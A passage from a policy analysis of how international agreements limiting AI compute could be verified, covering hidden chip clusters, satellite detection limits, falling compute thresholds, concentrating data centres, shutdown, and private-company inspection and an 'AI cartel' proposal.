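Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden chips to be the first thing that makes an agreement fail. Chip tracking and monitoring still work, at a higher cost, when a rule covers smaller amounts of compute, but smaller sites leave fewer traces. The estimate that satellites can detect sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single open study. A country might manage to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

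Some proposed rules would apply to much smaller clusters. The proposals that set a limit on training runs put it anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The strictest proposal would monitor clusters with as few as 16 H100s, about one six-hundredth of the smallest size that satellites can reliably find. Inspectors would depend on sales records and informants to find clusters this small.

More efficient training would also force compute limits down. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that rules based on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 5 × 10^23 after three years to cover the same capability.

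Governments could make verification easier by concentrating chips in fewer places. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest tax incentives for universities and small companies that keep their chips in large data centres. They also want large providers to report where their data centres are. However, with fewer, larger sites, an attacker would need to hit fewer targets, and each attack would affect more civilians. Mazarr gives the opposite advice, which is to disperse and duplicate AI infrastructure.

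A complete shutdown, the last resort in the table, has a similar problem. Koopmanschap and Barten regard it as reliable because an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one point, but they deliberately leave out legal and commercial obstacles. If the building also stores a hospital's records, inspectors would be reluctant to order a shutdown and the government reluctant to obey.

Their analysis also leaves open how the United States and China would check each other and what they would do about a violation. Inspectors at the gigawatt site might confirm the number of chips and the size of a declared training run, which would be much more than satellite pictures could show. They still would not know whether a shop or an air force would later use the finished model.

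### Private owners and ordinary users

Only the president can order an American nuclear launch, while the heads of private companies decide whether to release a powerful model. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) finds the nuclear comparison helpful here because it emphasises the danger of giving one person so much responsibility.

Private ownership makes inspection harder. A government can invite foreign inspectors to its own missile base, but it would need the owner's consent or a new law to let them into a company's data centre. The owner would have to protect its customers' secrets as well as its own.

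Vaynman and Volpe therefore want companies to join leading states in an "AI cartel" that sets common standards for military systems. Members might require these systems to carry a digital watermark, run on separate hardware or come with explanations of their decisions that people can check. Companies could gain access to government contracts and markets closed to outsiders. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets rules for nuclear exports, also began partly as a way to keep commercial competition fair.

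Separate hardware would make military and civilian AI somewhat easier to tell apart, as a missile silo is from a space launch pad. But Scher and Thiergart warn against putting AI data centres inside sensitive military sites, which inspectors would find harder to enter. A separate building outside a military base might meet both concerns. A watermark would help less, because a cheating state could run an unmarked military system on civilian chips. Vaynman and Volpe accept that their plan works only if secret advantages from cheating are short-lived and limited.

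Gibbons does point out that a nuclear weapon causes harm directly, whereas much of AI's possible harm comes after release, when people misuse a model for purposes such as cyberattacks or making biological weapons. A data centre that serves only paying customers could therefore still be dangerous. If one customer used its models to attack a foreign power grid, the victim might blame the government of the country hosting the data centre.
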